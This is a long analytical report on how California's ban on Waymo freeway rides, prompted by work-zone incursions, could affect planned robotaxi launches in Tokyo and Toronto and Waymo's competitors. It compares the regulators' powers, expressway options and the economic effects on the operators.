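In 2024 the government set a goal of shortening these reviews from about eleven months to two. If it meets that goal, Waymo could apply well into 2027 and still launch that year. But a question about work zones could take up much of the two months, because Waymo has not publicly explained why its updated cars drove into the closure near Burlingame.

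### Who can stop the cars

Each of the three approvals gives officials a way to stop or limit a service after launch.

The transport ministry can recommend a recall and order one if the manufacturer does not comply. If a car does not meet the safety standards, the ministry's regional office can order repairs and restrict how or where the car is used until they are made. The ministry can also suspend a taxi company's business for up to six months or revoke its licence.

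The public safety commission can instruct the company to change how it operates. It can also suspend the operating permit for up to six months or revoke it. A breach of traffic law is one ground for suspension or revocation, so the commission, unlike the Texas DMV, would not have to wait for an injury or prove that one was likely.

A local police chief can provisionally suspend a permit for up to 30 days before the commission decides. This power probably comes closest to matching the speed of California's order, but it is much broader because it stops driverless operation under the permit on every kind of road.

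The ministry also has a power over software that NHTSA lacks. Since 2020, companies have needed its permission to send out changes to a self-driving system that could affect whether a car meets the safety standards. Before any car received an update like Waymo's in June, the ministry could ask for evidence that it worked. That review might expose a weak fix, but waiting for it could also leave cars with a known fault for longer.

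In October 2023, a Level 4 driverless shuttle in Eiheiji, a town in Japan's Fukui prefecture, hit an unattended bicycle beside its path at low speed. Nobody was hurt, but the operator stopped the service and resumed it in March 2024, after improving how the shuttle detected bicycles. The suspension lasted more than four months, compared with about ten weeks for Waymo's first freeway pause. A slow shuttle on a fixed path is a poor guide to a city taxi service, but the case suggests that a lack of injuries would not guarantee a quick return to service.

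### Expressways

In its September announcement, Waymo promised rides across "key Tokyo neighborhoods" and did not mention expressways. Neither the companies nor the authorities appear to have said whether the service will use them, and the operating area for Toyota's cars was still undecided at the end of October.

Waymo's record in the United States suggests that it will start in Tokyo without freeway rides. It served 10 American cities in March 2026, when it briefed Japanese motoring journalists in Tokyo (Waymo, 2026), and 15 by September, but Aguilar Prieto reported that it offered freeway rides in only five of its operating areas when the pause began. In Phoenix, it carried the public without drivers for about five years before it added freeways.

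A service limited to ordinary streets would still suit many trips in central Tokyo. It would be less useful for trips to Haneda Airport, because taxis from the centre often take the Metropolitan Expressway, a network of toll roads. Haneda also lies outside the seven wards where Waymo tests.

This network would be a hard place to begin. Many stretches have narrow lanes and no hard shoulder, and some ramps join on the fast-lane side. A Level 4 car that cannot continue must stop safely on its own, which is difficult without a shoulder.

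Japanese authorities could keep the cars off expressways without stopping the rest of the service. The ministry could exclude expressways from the conditions in which the system may drive. Waymo could also leave expressways out of its operating plan, and would then need the commission's approval to add them. If the cars were already using expressways, the commission could change the conditions of the permit, which is the option closest to what the California DMV did in November.

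Naming the roads closed to driverless cars would work better than excluding roads by speed limit. Much of the Metropolitan Expressway has a limit of 60 km/h or less, and some ordinary main roads in Tokyo also allow 60. A rule that barred driverless cars from roads with limits above 60 km/h would leave much of the expressway open to them.

No Japanese official appears to have proposed an expressway exclusion for Waymo.

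### Road works and police on ordinary streets

Anderson attributed the American freeway pause to the cars' trouble with construction zones and emergency vehicles. Tokyo's ordinary streets have both, so keeping the service off freeways would remove only part of the problem.

Waymo blamed the spring incidents on two faults. The first, failing to recognise a closed lane, could happen wherever a crew puts out cones. The second, crossing the cones to avoid another hazard, should matter less in Tokyo if the cars stay off expressways. A slow car on a city street can usually brake instead, whereas stopping in a freeway lane is itself dangerous.

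Lower speeds also reduce the harm a mistake can do. At 65 mph, a common limit on California's freeways, a car has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 40 km/h. Since September 2026, the default limit on Japan's narrow residential roads has been 30 km/h.

Waymo's American record gives some reason for confidence about city work zones. The cars do most of their driving on city streets, yet all the work-zone entries that led to the June recall were on freeways. But the cars may have entered closed city lanes without anyone reporting it.

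Tokyo's road works also differ from the ones Waymo knows best. Crews often work at night, and private guards with lighted batons let traffic through a single open lane, one direction at a time. A car has to interpret the guard's signals to determine when to go. The planned service would run all night, so its cars would meet such sites often. Waymo has had more than a year of supervised driving in Tokyo to learn this, but has not published how often its test drivers had to take over at road works.

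Toyota is studying how to connect vehicles with traffic infrastructure. Approaching cars would recognise a road closure more easily from a radio signal than from a row of cones. Toyota has not proposed this as a remedy for Waymo's problem, and it would help only if temporary road works had suitable equipment.

In *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Campbell (2026) linked the ban to the Interstate 280 incident. That incident is harder to apply to Tokyo because it involved a traffic break, a manoeuvre police use on fast roads. A Tokyo service without expressways would be unlikely to encounter one.

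Police in Tokyo direct traffic by hand at crashes, events and broken traffic lights, and drivers must follow an officer's signals even when they contradict a working light. The software therefore has to recognise when a person in the road has authority over it. The evidence from American streets is mixed. In the November incident in Phoenix, a Waymo drove through police tape but stopped when an officer signalled, according to the company.

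Japanese law deals with this partly by requiring the permit holder to appoint a supervisor, who can be on board or watch remotely. If a car stops because it can no longer drive itself, the supervisor must check whether it needs to follow police instructions or make way for an emergency vehicle, and then arrange for it to do so. This could help when a car has stopped, but it would do less for a car like the one on Interstate 280, which kept trying to get past the police.

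The public safety commission could ask Waymo about all of this before granting a permit. A car that ignored an officer or drove into road works could seriously obstruct traffic, which is one of the five criteria. The commission could also ask for results from Tokyo, where Waymo can keep testing with drivers on board during the American pause. These tests don't need a Level 4 permit and could include expressways.

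### Reactions in Japan

Nihon Kotsu, GO and Toyota appear to have issued no statements about the ban or the pause by early December. The transport ministry, the National Police Agency and Tokyo's police also appear to have issued none. None of them had to decide anything immediately, because Waymo's cars in Tokyo still had drivers.

Even before the ban, some Japanese commentators doubted that driverless taxis would spread quickly. On the day of Toyota's announcement, the motoring critic Mitsuhiro Kunisawa argued in *トヨタ×ウェイモの無人タクシーには思わぬ壁がある* (2026) that technology was not the main obstacle and that Japan has a barrier of its own that technical progress alone cannot overcome. The events in California are consistent with his argument, but they show that the technology can also be an obstacle, at least on freeways.

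The Japanese government aims to have self-driving vehicles running in more than 100 places by 2027, according to Automotive World's *TIER IV and Newmo partner on made-in-Japan robotaxi service*. This target gives the government a reason to want Waymo's service, but it puts only limited pressure on officials to approve it quickly, because a village shuttle can count toward the target just as a Tokyo taxi fleet can.

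Waymo's partners also have reasons to continue. Nihon Kotsu's president, Yasuharu Wakabayashi, said in September that driverless cars would help with future driver shortages and operate alongside taxis with human drivers. GO plans to offer both in the same app. If Waymo needed another year, both companies could keep running their existing taxi businesses, so they have little reason to press for a launch before the cars are ready.

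## Ontario: the planned Toronto service

On 16 October 2026, less than four weeks before California's freeway ban, Waymo announced that it would soon begin testing in Toronto and hoped to carry its first passengers there in 2028.

The nationwide pause is unlikely to delay the Toronto launch by itself. Waymo's cars in the city still have drivers, the launch is more than a year away, and the service could start without expressways. A bigger obstacle is that Ontario allows self-driving cars on its roads only for testing, under a regulation that expires on 13 October 2027. The province has to decide what will replace it, and that decision is where California's findings could matter most.

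### The plan announced in October

Toronto is Waymo's first Canadian market. The company said Ontario's government had approved it for a provincial pilot programme, according to The Canadian Press' *Waymo to launch robotaxis in Toronto* (2026). Waymo would start in the autumn by mapping streets in high definition and testing with a driver at the wheel. Vorano (2026) reported in *Waymo to map Toronto ahead of planned 2028 robotaxi launch* that the first cars are electric Jaguar I-Pace SUVs, which staff drive manually at first.

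Waymo's partner is Element Fleet Management, a Toronto company that will maintain the cars and handle customer service. The two companies promised "hundreds of roles", including jobs for test drivers. Element could not simply take over the test fleet, because Ontario requires the applicant to own the cars and to have built them or converted them to drive themselves.

On 3 November, two days before the Burlingame incident, MobileSyrup's *Waymo cars already appearing on Toronto streets despite worries* (2026) reported that residents had begun to see the cars and were raising safety concerns.

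### What Ontario requires before the driver leaves the car

*Ontario Regulation 306/15* (Government of Ontario, 2015) sets the rules for the pilot programme. It allows self-driving cars on public roads only for testing, and only if the Registrar of Motor Vehicles has approved their owner to test them. The Registrar can attach any conditions to an approval, and can refuse one if not satisfied that the testing will be safe.

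The regulation treats a person in the driver's seat as the driver even while the software is driving. That person must stay in the seat and monitor the car. If one of Waymo's test cars drove into a closed lane in Toronto today, the specialist at the wheel would count as its driver under traffic law.

Ontario has allowed tests without a driver since 2019. A company that already has approval must apply again before it takes the driver out. Ontario Ministry of Transportation's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Pilot Application Form* (2023) lists the extra conditions:

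- The company declares that earlier tests have shown the technology to be safe, and describes the operational design domain.
- Someone must be able to bring the car to a safe stop, either a trained passenger with a switch or a remote operator.
- The company accepts full liability, and its insurer agrees to pay for injuries and damage whether or not the company was at fault.
- The company tells the city where it will test and puts signs on the cars.
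- The ministry, the city, the police and first responders receive a written plan for how the cars will behave around construction zones, police and emergency vehicles.
- Testing on a provincial highway needs the ministry's separate approval.

The written plan covers both kinds of incident that came before California's ban, but it only describes what a car is supposed to do. Waymo had designed its June software update to handle work zones better, so it could have written a good plan in October. Three cars with that update still drove into the closure near Burlingame.

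Besides a plan, the Ontario Ministry of Transportation can require an applicant to provide "tangible evidence" that its cars deal with traffic effectively and lawfully, such as test videos or a demonstration. The ministry could use this to ask Waymo how its current software performs at lane closures, though the form sets no pass rate. In its *Automated Vehicle (AV) Pilot Application Guide* (2023), the ministry tells applicants to allow five to ten business days for a decision, which leaves it little time to check such evidence independently.

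### Reporting, and how Ontario can stop a test

A company in the pilot must report any collision to the Registrar within ten days. It also meets the ministry every six months and files an annual report on its distances, speeds, weather conditions and unplanned disengagements. A disengagement happens when the software hands over control or a person takes it.

While Waymo's cars have drivers, the disengagement reports could reveal trouble with work zones, because the driver would presumably take over if the car headed between the cones. The reports would be less useful once the drivers are gone, because a car could enter a closed lane without hitting anything or disengaging, and Waymo would not have to report it within ten days. The province's transport minister can demand a report on any aspect of the testing, but would first need a reason to ask for one.

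The Registrar can revoke an approval if, in his or her opinion, the company has not tested safely or will not do so. Revocation does not require an injury, and the regulation gives the company no time to fix the problem first. It takes effect the day an official delivers the notice by hand, or the next business day if the notice is emailed. Ontario could therefore stop a test much faster than Texas could restrict a commercial service.

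Revocation, however, would stop all of a company's testing, a drastic response to a problem on expressways. The regulation does not specify whether the Registrar can add a condition to an approval already in force. The application form suggests that the Registrar can, because applicants agree to comply with "any additional requirements imposed by the Registrar". If a company disputed this, the Registrar could probably revoke the approval and issue a new one that excluded expressways.

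### What the city can decide

Toronto has little say over the tests. The City of Toronto's *Testing Automated Vehicles in Toronto* explains that the city has no by-laws specifically about automated vehicles and the province regulates their use on public roads. The city must receive notice and the work-zone plan before driverless tests begin, but it has no power under the pilot to reject them. It has published guidelines on what the plan should contain, but companies don't have to follow them. Transport for London, by contrast, can refuse consent to a driverless service.

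Toronto has more power over the business of carrying passengers, because it licenses ride-hailing companies such as Uber. John Michael McGrath, a journalist at the Ontario public broadcaster TVO, suggested that the city could use this power to impose what would amount to a congestion charge on driverless cars and to limit their number in the busiest areas at peak times. He warned in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Can the city learn from past mistakes?* (McGrath, 2026) that the province might overrule such measures, as it had with bike lanes and speed enforcement.

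The city can also help without any new power by telling Waymo where crews will be working on its streets. Part of Waymo's response to its spring incidents was to identify planned road closures in advance.

### The debate in October

Supporters and critics of the Toronto plan made their arguments in October without knowing about the ban, although Waymo's June recall over construction zones was already public.

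The provincial government broadly favours automated vehicles, which McGrath attributed to its wish to support jobs in Ontario's car industry. In *Waymo to begin robotaxi pilot in Toronto*, McLauchlan (2026) reported that technology groups reacted largely positively. The Toronto chapter of Build Canada, which had already urged the city to adopt self-driving cars early, welcomed the announcement. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry policy group, pointed to possible economic benefits and jobs.

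Zeeshan Qadri, who heads the industry association AUVSI Maple Canada, based his support on safety, telling Vorano that Waymo had "reduced the rate of accidents" in every city where it had launched. Waymo's published figures do not show this, because they cover only its own cars. A few hundred or thousand robotaxis could have very few crashes without noticeably changing a city's crash rate. Vorano reported that Waymo would still have to convince governments that its cars were safe.

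Technologists for Democracy, a group of technology workers and activists, had opposed Waymo's arrival since the spring. In an open letter, the group raised concerns about privacy, control of Canadian data, drivers' jobs and congestion. On the day of the announcement, it asked governments to pause the rollout and consult residents.

McGrath agreed about congestion, arguing that more cars, with or without human drivers, would not solve any of Toronto's problems. He argued that even a small number of cautious robotaxis would visibly irritate other drivers. He thought those drivers might be a greater threat to Waymo than the city council, because Ontario Premier Doug Ford listens to angry motorists.

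He wanted the city to start work on rules soon after its October election. He wrote that technology companies often start small and can mobilise their users against regulation by the time politicians attempt it, citing Uber and TikTok as examples. This is a good argument for acting before 2028, since Waymo has no riders in Toronto yet, but a weaker one for settling the details now, because nobody knows how many cars Waymo will bring or where they will drive.

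Snow is a more specific concern. The Canadian Press reported that sceptics think automated vehicles struggle in bad weather and heavy traffic. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, responded in general terms that the company was committed to safer streets and more accessible transport. On its Toronto page, Waymo says it is building the sixth generation of its driving system to operate safely in "diverse weather conditions". The Jaguars now in Toronto use the fifth generation, so their first winter there will only partly test the system Waymo is preparing for snow.

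The crash record that Qadri praised comes from metropolitan areas that rarely get much snow. Results from Denver, where Waymo also carries passengers, would be more useful to Ontario. The province could limit the risk by restricting when the cars drive. The Ontario Ministry of Transportation's *Ontario's Automated Vehicle Pilot Program*, a 2021 summary, warned that conditions might prevent driverless testing in bad weather. A similar limit on a commercial service would leave riders without robotaxis on some of the days they most wanted them.

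### Canadian reactions to the ban

On the afternoon of 17 November, the Toronto broadcaster CityNews ran an Associated Press story about Waymo's nationwide pause. BNN Bloomberg, a Canadian business channel, published the Associated Press story *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) the same day. The Canadian technology site MobileSyrup covered the pause on 18 November in *Waymo pulls cars off U.S. highways following California ban* (2026).

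Ontario's government, the City of Toronto and Element have made no known public statements on the ban. Waymo is not known to have said what the ban means for Toronto or to have changed its 2028 target. Officials had no immediate decision to make, since the cars in Toronto had drivers. The city council elected in October had also just begun its term.

Qadri, McGrath and Technologists for Democracy are not known to have commented on the ban either. The ban gives the opponents a new reason for the pause they had already requested. It also complicates McGrath's description of Waymos as more cautious than most human drivers, because the cars near Burlingame drove into a closed lane. The description may still be true in ordinary traffic.

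### Toronto's expressways

Waymo does not appear to have said whether its Toronto service will use expressways. Its announcement, which McLauchlan quoted, mentioned mapping "local street networks". This suggests that Waymo will start on ordinary streets, but the phrase describes the start of testing, not the area Waymo will serve in 2028.

Waymo's American record is better evidence, since most of the operating areas Aguilar Prieto counted had no freeway rides even before the pause. A first service in Toronto would therefore probably stay on city streets. Trips to Pearson Airport would be affected most, because the airport is far from downtown and most drivers take an expressway to get there. Pearson is also mostly in Mississauga, a neighbouring city that Waymo would have to notify before testing driverless cars there.

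Ontario could keep driverless test cars off some expressways by refusing the separate approval they need for provincial highways. This would keep them off Highway 401, which crosses the north of Toronto, but may not keep them off the Gardiner Expressway and the Don Valley Parkway, the two expressways closest to downtown. The city has traditionally owned both, but agreed in 2023 to hand them to the province. If they still count as city roads when Waymo applies, the application form would require only that Waymo notify the city, and the Registrar would have to impose a condition to exclude them.

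Ontario already controls routes more closely for automated trucks. *Ontario's 10-Year Automated Commercial Vehicle Pilot Program Now Underway* (2025), an article by the Canadian law firm BLG, describes a separate pilot that limits trucks to routes the ministry has approved. The province could do the same for robotaxis, though it is not known to have proposed this.

None of these limits would stop Waymo from testing on expressways with a driver. The form requires separate approval for provincial highways only when a car has no driver. The Associated Press reported that Waymo was still running tests with a driver in the United States during the pause, and it could do the same in Toronto.

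### How much a 2028 launch depends on the pause

The pause would have to last almost 14 months to still be in force at the start of 2028. The first pause, in 2026, lasted about ten weeks. Even a 14-month pause would not prevent a service limited to city streets.

Waymo cannot avoid the end of Ontario's pilot in the same way. The province created the pilot in 2016 to last ten years. About five weeks before it was due to end, Government of Ontario's *Ontario Regulation 268/25* (2025) extended it to 13 October 2027. That amendment took effect the day the government filed it, so another extension could be quick.

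An extension would let Waymo keep testing. It might also let Waymo carry its first passengers as part of a test, since the regulation does not mention members of the public. Charging fares would be harder to justify because an approved company may use its cars "only for testing purposes", so a commercial service would probably need new rules.

Ontario has been slow to write such rules. In September 2021, the Ontario Ministry of Transportation proposed several changes to the pilot, including letting vehicles with manufacturers' test plates carry goods and charge a fee. It decided against them nearly four years later, on 8 August 2025 (*Automated Vehicles Pilot Project*, 2021). At that pace, rules proposed in December 2026 would not be ready until the autumn of 2030. The province now has a stronger reason to hurry, because a company it has approved has announced a launch date.

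The ban is more likely to affect the content of those rules than their timing. Ontario could require companies to report every entry into a closed lane, or give the Registrar a clear power to restrict driving by type of road, which California's DMV has had since April 2026. There is no sign yet that it plans to do either.

Waymo will also need permission to test without drivers, probably in 2027. If California still considers its freeway driving an imminent hazard then, the Registrar may find it hard to accept a declaration that the same technology is safe on Ontario's expressways. Waymo could avoid this problem by leaving expressways out of its application. If California's review found that the cars also misread closures on city streets, Waymo would have a much harder time, because a Toronto service could not operate without using those streets.

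## Competing robotaxi operators

California's freeway restriction applies only to Waymo, but few rivals can take the trips it has lost. Waymo was the first company in the United States to offer driverless freeway rides to the public, and its main American competitor, Tesla, still kept its driverless cars off highways in September 2026. People who want a fast ride to the airport are more likely to go back to a car with a human driver than to switch to another robotaxi.

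The ban could still help rivals by slowing Waymo's growth. It could also hurt them later, when they want to use freeways themselves.

### Where the rivals carry passengers

Tesla's driverless service is concentrated in Texas and Florida, where it faces fewer regulatory obstacles. On 19 November, two days after Waymo's pause became public, Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* listed eight cities in those two states as served. Austin and Dallas have the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, and the other six have the Model Y. Miami's inclusion is doubtful because 凤凰网's *马斯克警告Cybercab风险* (2026) reported that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders on 3 December that a Miami service was coming soon. Musk may have meant the Cybercab.

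Tesla was growing quickly before the ban. In one week of October, it drove more robotaxi miles than Waymo in Austin, and Musk declared the competition over. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) noted that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally. Tesla has since overtaken Waymo in robotaxis registered in Texas, according to *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 6 December.

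Zoox, owned by Amazon, also builds a vehicle without a steering wheel. It opened its service to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in San Francisco two months later, with free rides at first. Faisal reported that Zoox's vehicles are now on Uber's app in Las Vegas.

Uber no longer develops its own self-driving system and instead offers rides in other companies' cars. These included Waymo's cars in Phoenix until 2026, when the two companies ended their three-year pilot there as their strategies diverged (Popa, 2026, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*). On 2 December, Uber and Hyundai-backed Motional removed the safety drivers from their robotaxis in Las Vegas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*.

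The three large Chinese operators, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, carry most of their passengers in China and are expanding in the Gulf. They were adding cities quickly in 2025 and 2026, so the table lists only their main services.

| Operator | Main passenger services | Person at the wheel | Freeways | Main permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Texas and Florida | Eight cities, including Miami according to Kothari | No | No, as of September 2026 | Texas requires an authorisation; Florida requires no permit |
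| Tesla, California | San Francisco Bay Area | Yes | Yes | State permit to carry passengers with a driver |
| Zoox | Las Vegas, San Francisco | No | Not at launch in 2025 | Federal exemption for its vehicle; California driverless testing permit |
| Uber and Wayve | London | Yes | Unclear | Private hire licences from Transport for London |
| Baidu | Wuhan and other Chinese cities, Dubai | No in Wuhan and Dubai | On its Wuhan airport route | Local Chinese permits; Dubai driverless permit |
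| Pony.ai | Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Shenzhen | No in much of its service | On its Beijing airport route, at first with safety staff | Driverless permits in all four cities |
| WeRide | Abu Dhabi, Guangzhou, Beijing | No in parts of Abu Dhabi | Unclear | Driverless permit from the United Arab Emirates |

Robotaxi services in China have also taken passengers onto fast roads on their airport routes, but they are too far away for Waymo's riders in Phoenix or Los Angeles to use instead.

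### Which rivals the California order reaches

The DMV wrote its freeway condition into Waymo's permits, so the condition does not apply to other companies with driverless permits. Since April 2026, the DMV has had the power to add a similar condition to those companies' permits.

A company that keeps a human driver needs no driverless permit. California's rules do not cover driver-assistance systems that a person has to monitor, and Tesla classifies the system it sells to drivers as one of these. Kothari said Tesla's Bay Area cars have drivers because of California's rules. In 2025 the California Public Utilities Commission gave Tesla an ordinary permit to carry passengers in cars with drivers. A Tesla can therefore take a paying passenger along US 101 past Burlingame with the software doing most of the driving, while a driverless Waymo cannot use the road even when empty.

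EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reported that Waymo relies on the same distinction to keep testing on freeways. Waymo could probably also offer supervised freeway rides if its other permissions allowed them, but it has not announced any, and paying a driver for every airport trip would remove much of the financial advantage of a robotaxi.

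The two kinds of car differ more in law than in practice. A Tesla's software could misread a row of cones on US 101 just as Waymo's did. If the driver then took the wheel, the car would stay out of the work zone, and the public would probably never hear about it. Supervision therefore makes the car safer as long as the driver is paying attention, but the absence of known incidents in a supervised service is weak evidence of how the software would behave alone.

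Other companies are still moving towards driverless service in California. On 24 November, a week after the ban became public, Focal News' *Uber Launches Driverless Robotaxi Testing in Bay Area* (2026) reported that Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro had begun testing electric SUVs with nobody at the wheel in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. The companies plan to open the service to the public in early 2027. Uber is returning to a business it left after a fatal crash in Arizona and a lawsuit over trade secrets (Maxwell, *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*, 2026).

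The DMV's finding against Waymo has not kept new robotaxi operators off California's streets. The four cities lie along US 101 and Interstate 280, the freeways where Waymo had problems in November, and a robotaxi service there would be much more useful if it could use those freeways. The partners will need a DMV deployment permit to charge fares, and the DMV could then ask how their cars handle a closed lane.

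California's order doesn't apply to the Chinese companies' services abroad, and a federal rule largely keeps them from competing with Waymo in the United States. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department barred automated driving software from companies linked to China, starting with 2027 model-year cars. If Waymo's pause helps Baidu at all, it will be in a place where both want to operate. London is the most likely place, because Uber and Lyft both announced in December 2025 that they planned to test Baidu's cars there. Baidu's cars would have to pass the same British checks as Waymo's.

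### What Waymo loses without freeways

*Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Cybercab ride that avoided freeways and took 70 minutes. The trip normally takes about 10 minutes by highway. The passenger was travelling from a supermarket to the Domain, a shopping district, both in north Austin. The fare was $20. Tesla's app had shown him an estimated price but not an estimated time.

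The detour was bad for the operator too. A $20 trip that takes 10 minutes brings in $120 an hour. If the same trip takes 70 minutes, it brings in about $17 an hour, before counting the time the car spends driving empty to its next passenger.

This case overstates what Waymo loses by pausing freeway trips. Riders in the Reddit discussion Lambert cites said Tesla's cars also avoid street-level railway crossings. The Cybercab apparently had to follow a rail line far to the south to reach a bridge, so the lack of highway driving explains only part of the extra hour.

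A trip from San Francisco's airport to the city centre is closer to Waymo's situation. The distance is about 14 miles by US 101. Suppose a car averages 45 mph by freeway and 20 mph on city streets, and that both routes are the same length:

- By freeway: 14 / 45 hours, or about 19 minutes.
- By city streets: 14 / 20 hours, or 42 minutes.

Whatever the fare, if it is the same on both routes, the car earns 20/45, or 44 percent, as much per hour on city streets as on the freeway. The speeds are assumptions, and a traffic jam on US 101 would narrow the gap. Waymo could charge more for the longer ride, but few passengers would want to pay extra to arrive 23 minutes later.

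Waymo seems to have lost San Francisco riders' trips to this airport entirely, since Barmann reported in November that they could no longer take a Waymo there. The damage is smaller elsewhere. Waymo served Phoenix's airport for years before it offered freeway rides, and Faisal reported that the company still offers rides from six airports.

The effect on Waymo as a whole depends on how many of its trips used freeways. Faisal said Waymo has more than 4,000 cars and provides half a million paid rides a week, or about 18 rides per car per day. If one ride in twenty had used a freeway and each of those now took 23 minutes longer, Waymo would need about 9,600 extra hours of driving a week, or roughly 20 minutes per car per day.

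That average cost is small for a company of Waymo's size, but it is concentrated in the five markets that had freeway rides, including the sprawling cities of Los Angeles and Phoenix. The calculation also assumes that passengers will accept slower rides. Many will not, and some of them may stop using Waymo for short trips too.

Waymo offered freeway routes only when they were "meaningfully faster", according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US* (2025). So the trips it has lost are those for which city streets are the worst substitute.

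Uber and Lyft are well placed to pick up riders who want freeway trips, because their human drivers can use any freeway. In Austin, Tesla's driverless cars don't use freeways either, so the pause has removed an advantage Waymo had over Tesla there but hasn't made Tesla's service any faster.

### How the rivals handle work zones and emergencies

No public figures allow a fair comparison of how often different companies' robotaxis enter closed lanes. Federal crash reports leave out cases where a robotaxi enters a closed lane without a collision, regardless of operator. The known incidents involve cars, roads and reporting rules too different to rank the companies.

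The nearest equivalent to Waymo's trouble occurred in August 2025, when a Baidu robotaxi carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing, China. The passenger was unhurt. The incident shows that other companies' cars can also misread a construction site, with worse results than at Burlingame, but it involved one car on a city street and is not evidence of a repeated fault like Waymo's.

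In December 2025, Zoox recalled 332 vehicles because its software could let them cross the centre line near junctions or stop in front of oncoming traffic. Like Waymo in November 2026, Zoox reported no collisions from the fault. The recall suggests Zoox accepts that a car in the wrong lane is a safety defect even when nobody is hurt, which is close to the DMV's position on Waymo.

Tesla's longest record with emergency vehicles comes from cars with human drivers. In 2021 NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit vehicles at emergency scenes, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to improve the warnings to drivers. Tesla's robotaxis run much newer software, so those crashes are poor evidence of how a Cybercab would respond to a police car today.

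More recently, Musk told shareholders on 3 December that Tesla's own fleet did not cover a wider area because the company had to expand carefully, 凤凰网 reported. He said Tesla needed to know that its cars could cope with especially dangerous intersections or complicated railway crossings, and he wanted to keep casualties at or near zero. He was explaining Tesla's pace, not commenting on Waymo's ban. The approach is sensible, although avoiding roads the cars can't yet handle leads to detours like the one in Austin.

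A Cybercab that enters a work zone would also be hard to remove, because it has no steering wheel or pedals that a police officer or construction worker could use to drive it out. Musk said that Tesla's staff connect to a stuck car remotely and drive it like a radio-controlled toy. The tools that would let private owners do the same were not ready. "So we actually haven't finished the software," he said at the meeting, according to *Elon Musk Is Rushing a Tesla Business Move* (Landymore, 2026). Moving the car quickly would be especially important on a freeway, where a stopped car is itself a danger.

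Musk had earlier given a reason to expect Tesla to do better than Waymo on fast roads. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Musk argued that these sensors can contradict each other, which adds risk, and concluded that "Waymos can't drive on highways", according to eWeek. He replied "Congrats" when Waymo opened freeway rides in November 2025.

Waymo's freeway pause gives only superficial support to Musk's claim about conflicts between sensors, because neither of the two faults that Waymo reported to NHTSA was such a conflict. Lambert also found that Tesla's driverless cars, which rely on cameras, were still not using Austin's highways ten months after Musk congratulated Waymo.

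In London, Uber and Wayve's drivers have to stop a car that heads towards a closed lane, so the service's safety record will reflect the combined performance of the drivers and the software.

### Investors

CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026) called the halt a setback to Waymo's rapid expansion in the United States and abroad. By 6 December, according to Faisal's summary, the Wall Street Journal was reporting that a run of setbacks had hurt Waymo's reputation among riders and on Wall Street. These setbacks included the freeway pause and NHTSA's school-bus investigation. In November, the council in Washington, D.C. split 3-3 on a proposal for driverless testing permits, which stalled Waymo's planned 2026 launch there.

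The only available figure for what investors would pay suggests the opposite. A February investment round valued Waymo at $126 billion. In early December, more than two weeks after the ban became public, Bloomberg reported that Waymo was discussing a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $140 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI, which labels the story a rumour. That would be an 11 percent increase.

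If the talks lead to a sale at that price, investors will have judged that the freeway problem is temporary or that freeways are a small part of Waymo's value. They might still have paid more without the ban, because Waymo added cities and cars between February and December.

### Whether the ban helps or hurts them

Faisal argues that rivals stand to gain because Waymo's setbacks came just as Tesla and Zoox were competing harder. Faisal sees the gap narrowing but adds that Waymo remains far ahead in commercial driverless miles. Faisal does not attribute any of the rivals' growth to the freeway ban, and the dates would not support doing so. Tesla's best week in Austin came in October, and Uber and Motional had been preparing their Las Vegas service long before they removed the drivers.

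The pause may help rivals more by diverting Waymo's attention than by sending them its passengers. Engineers who are improving how Waymo's cars handle work zones have less time to prepare for a new city, and officials there have a new question to ask the company. A rival could use the delay to sign up riders first. This would matter most in places where Waymo has not yet launched, such as London, and least in San Francisco, where it already has a large service on city streets.

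The opposite view is that one company's failure makes regulators and the public stricter with every operator. Bryan Reimer comes closest to this view in demanding that robotaxis be far safer than human drivers. He was talking about Waymo, but a competitor with far fewer driverless miles would find it harder to prove it met his standard, even if its cars were just as safe.

California approved Waymo's expansion the year after Cruise's suspension, which is some evidence against a general tightening of robotaxi regulation. The new Bay Area tests by Uber, Lucid and Nuro are consistent with this so far.

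On freeways, however, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the DMV has now described what it wants a driverless car to do. The department would find it hard to demand this of Waymo, the company with the most freeway experience, and then let a newcomer onto US 101 without it. The same would apply to Tesla if it wanted to remove the drivers from its Bay Area cars.

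Rivals may also benefit from Waymo's work on the problem. If the DMV accepts Waymo's evidence and publishes what persuaded it, the next applicant will know how many work zones to test and what counts as passing. If the DMV keeps those details confidential, each company will have to work them out for itself. The Uber partnership could be among the first to do so, since it hopes to carry the public in early 2027.
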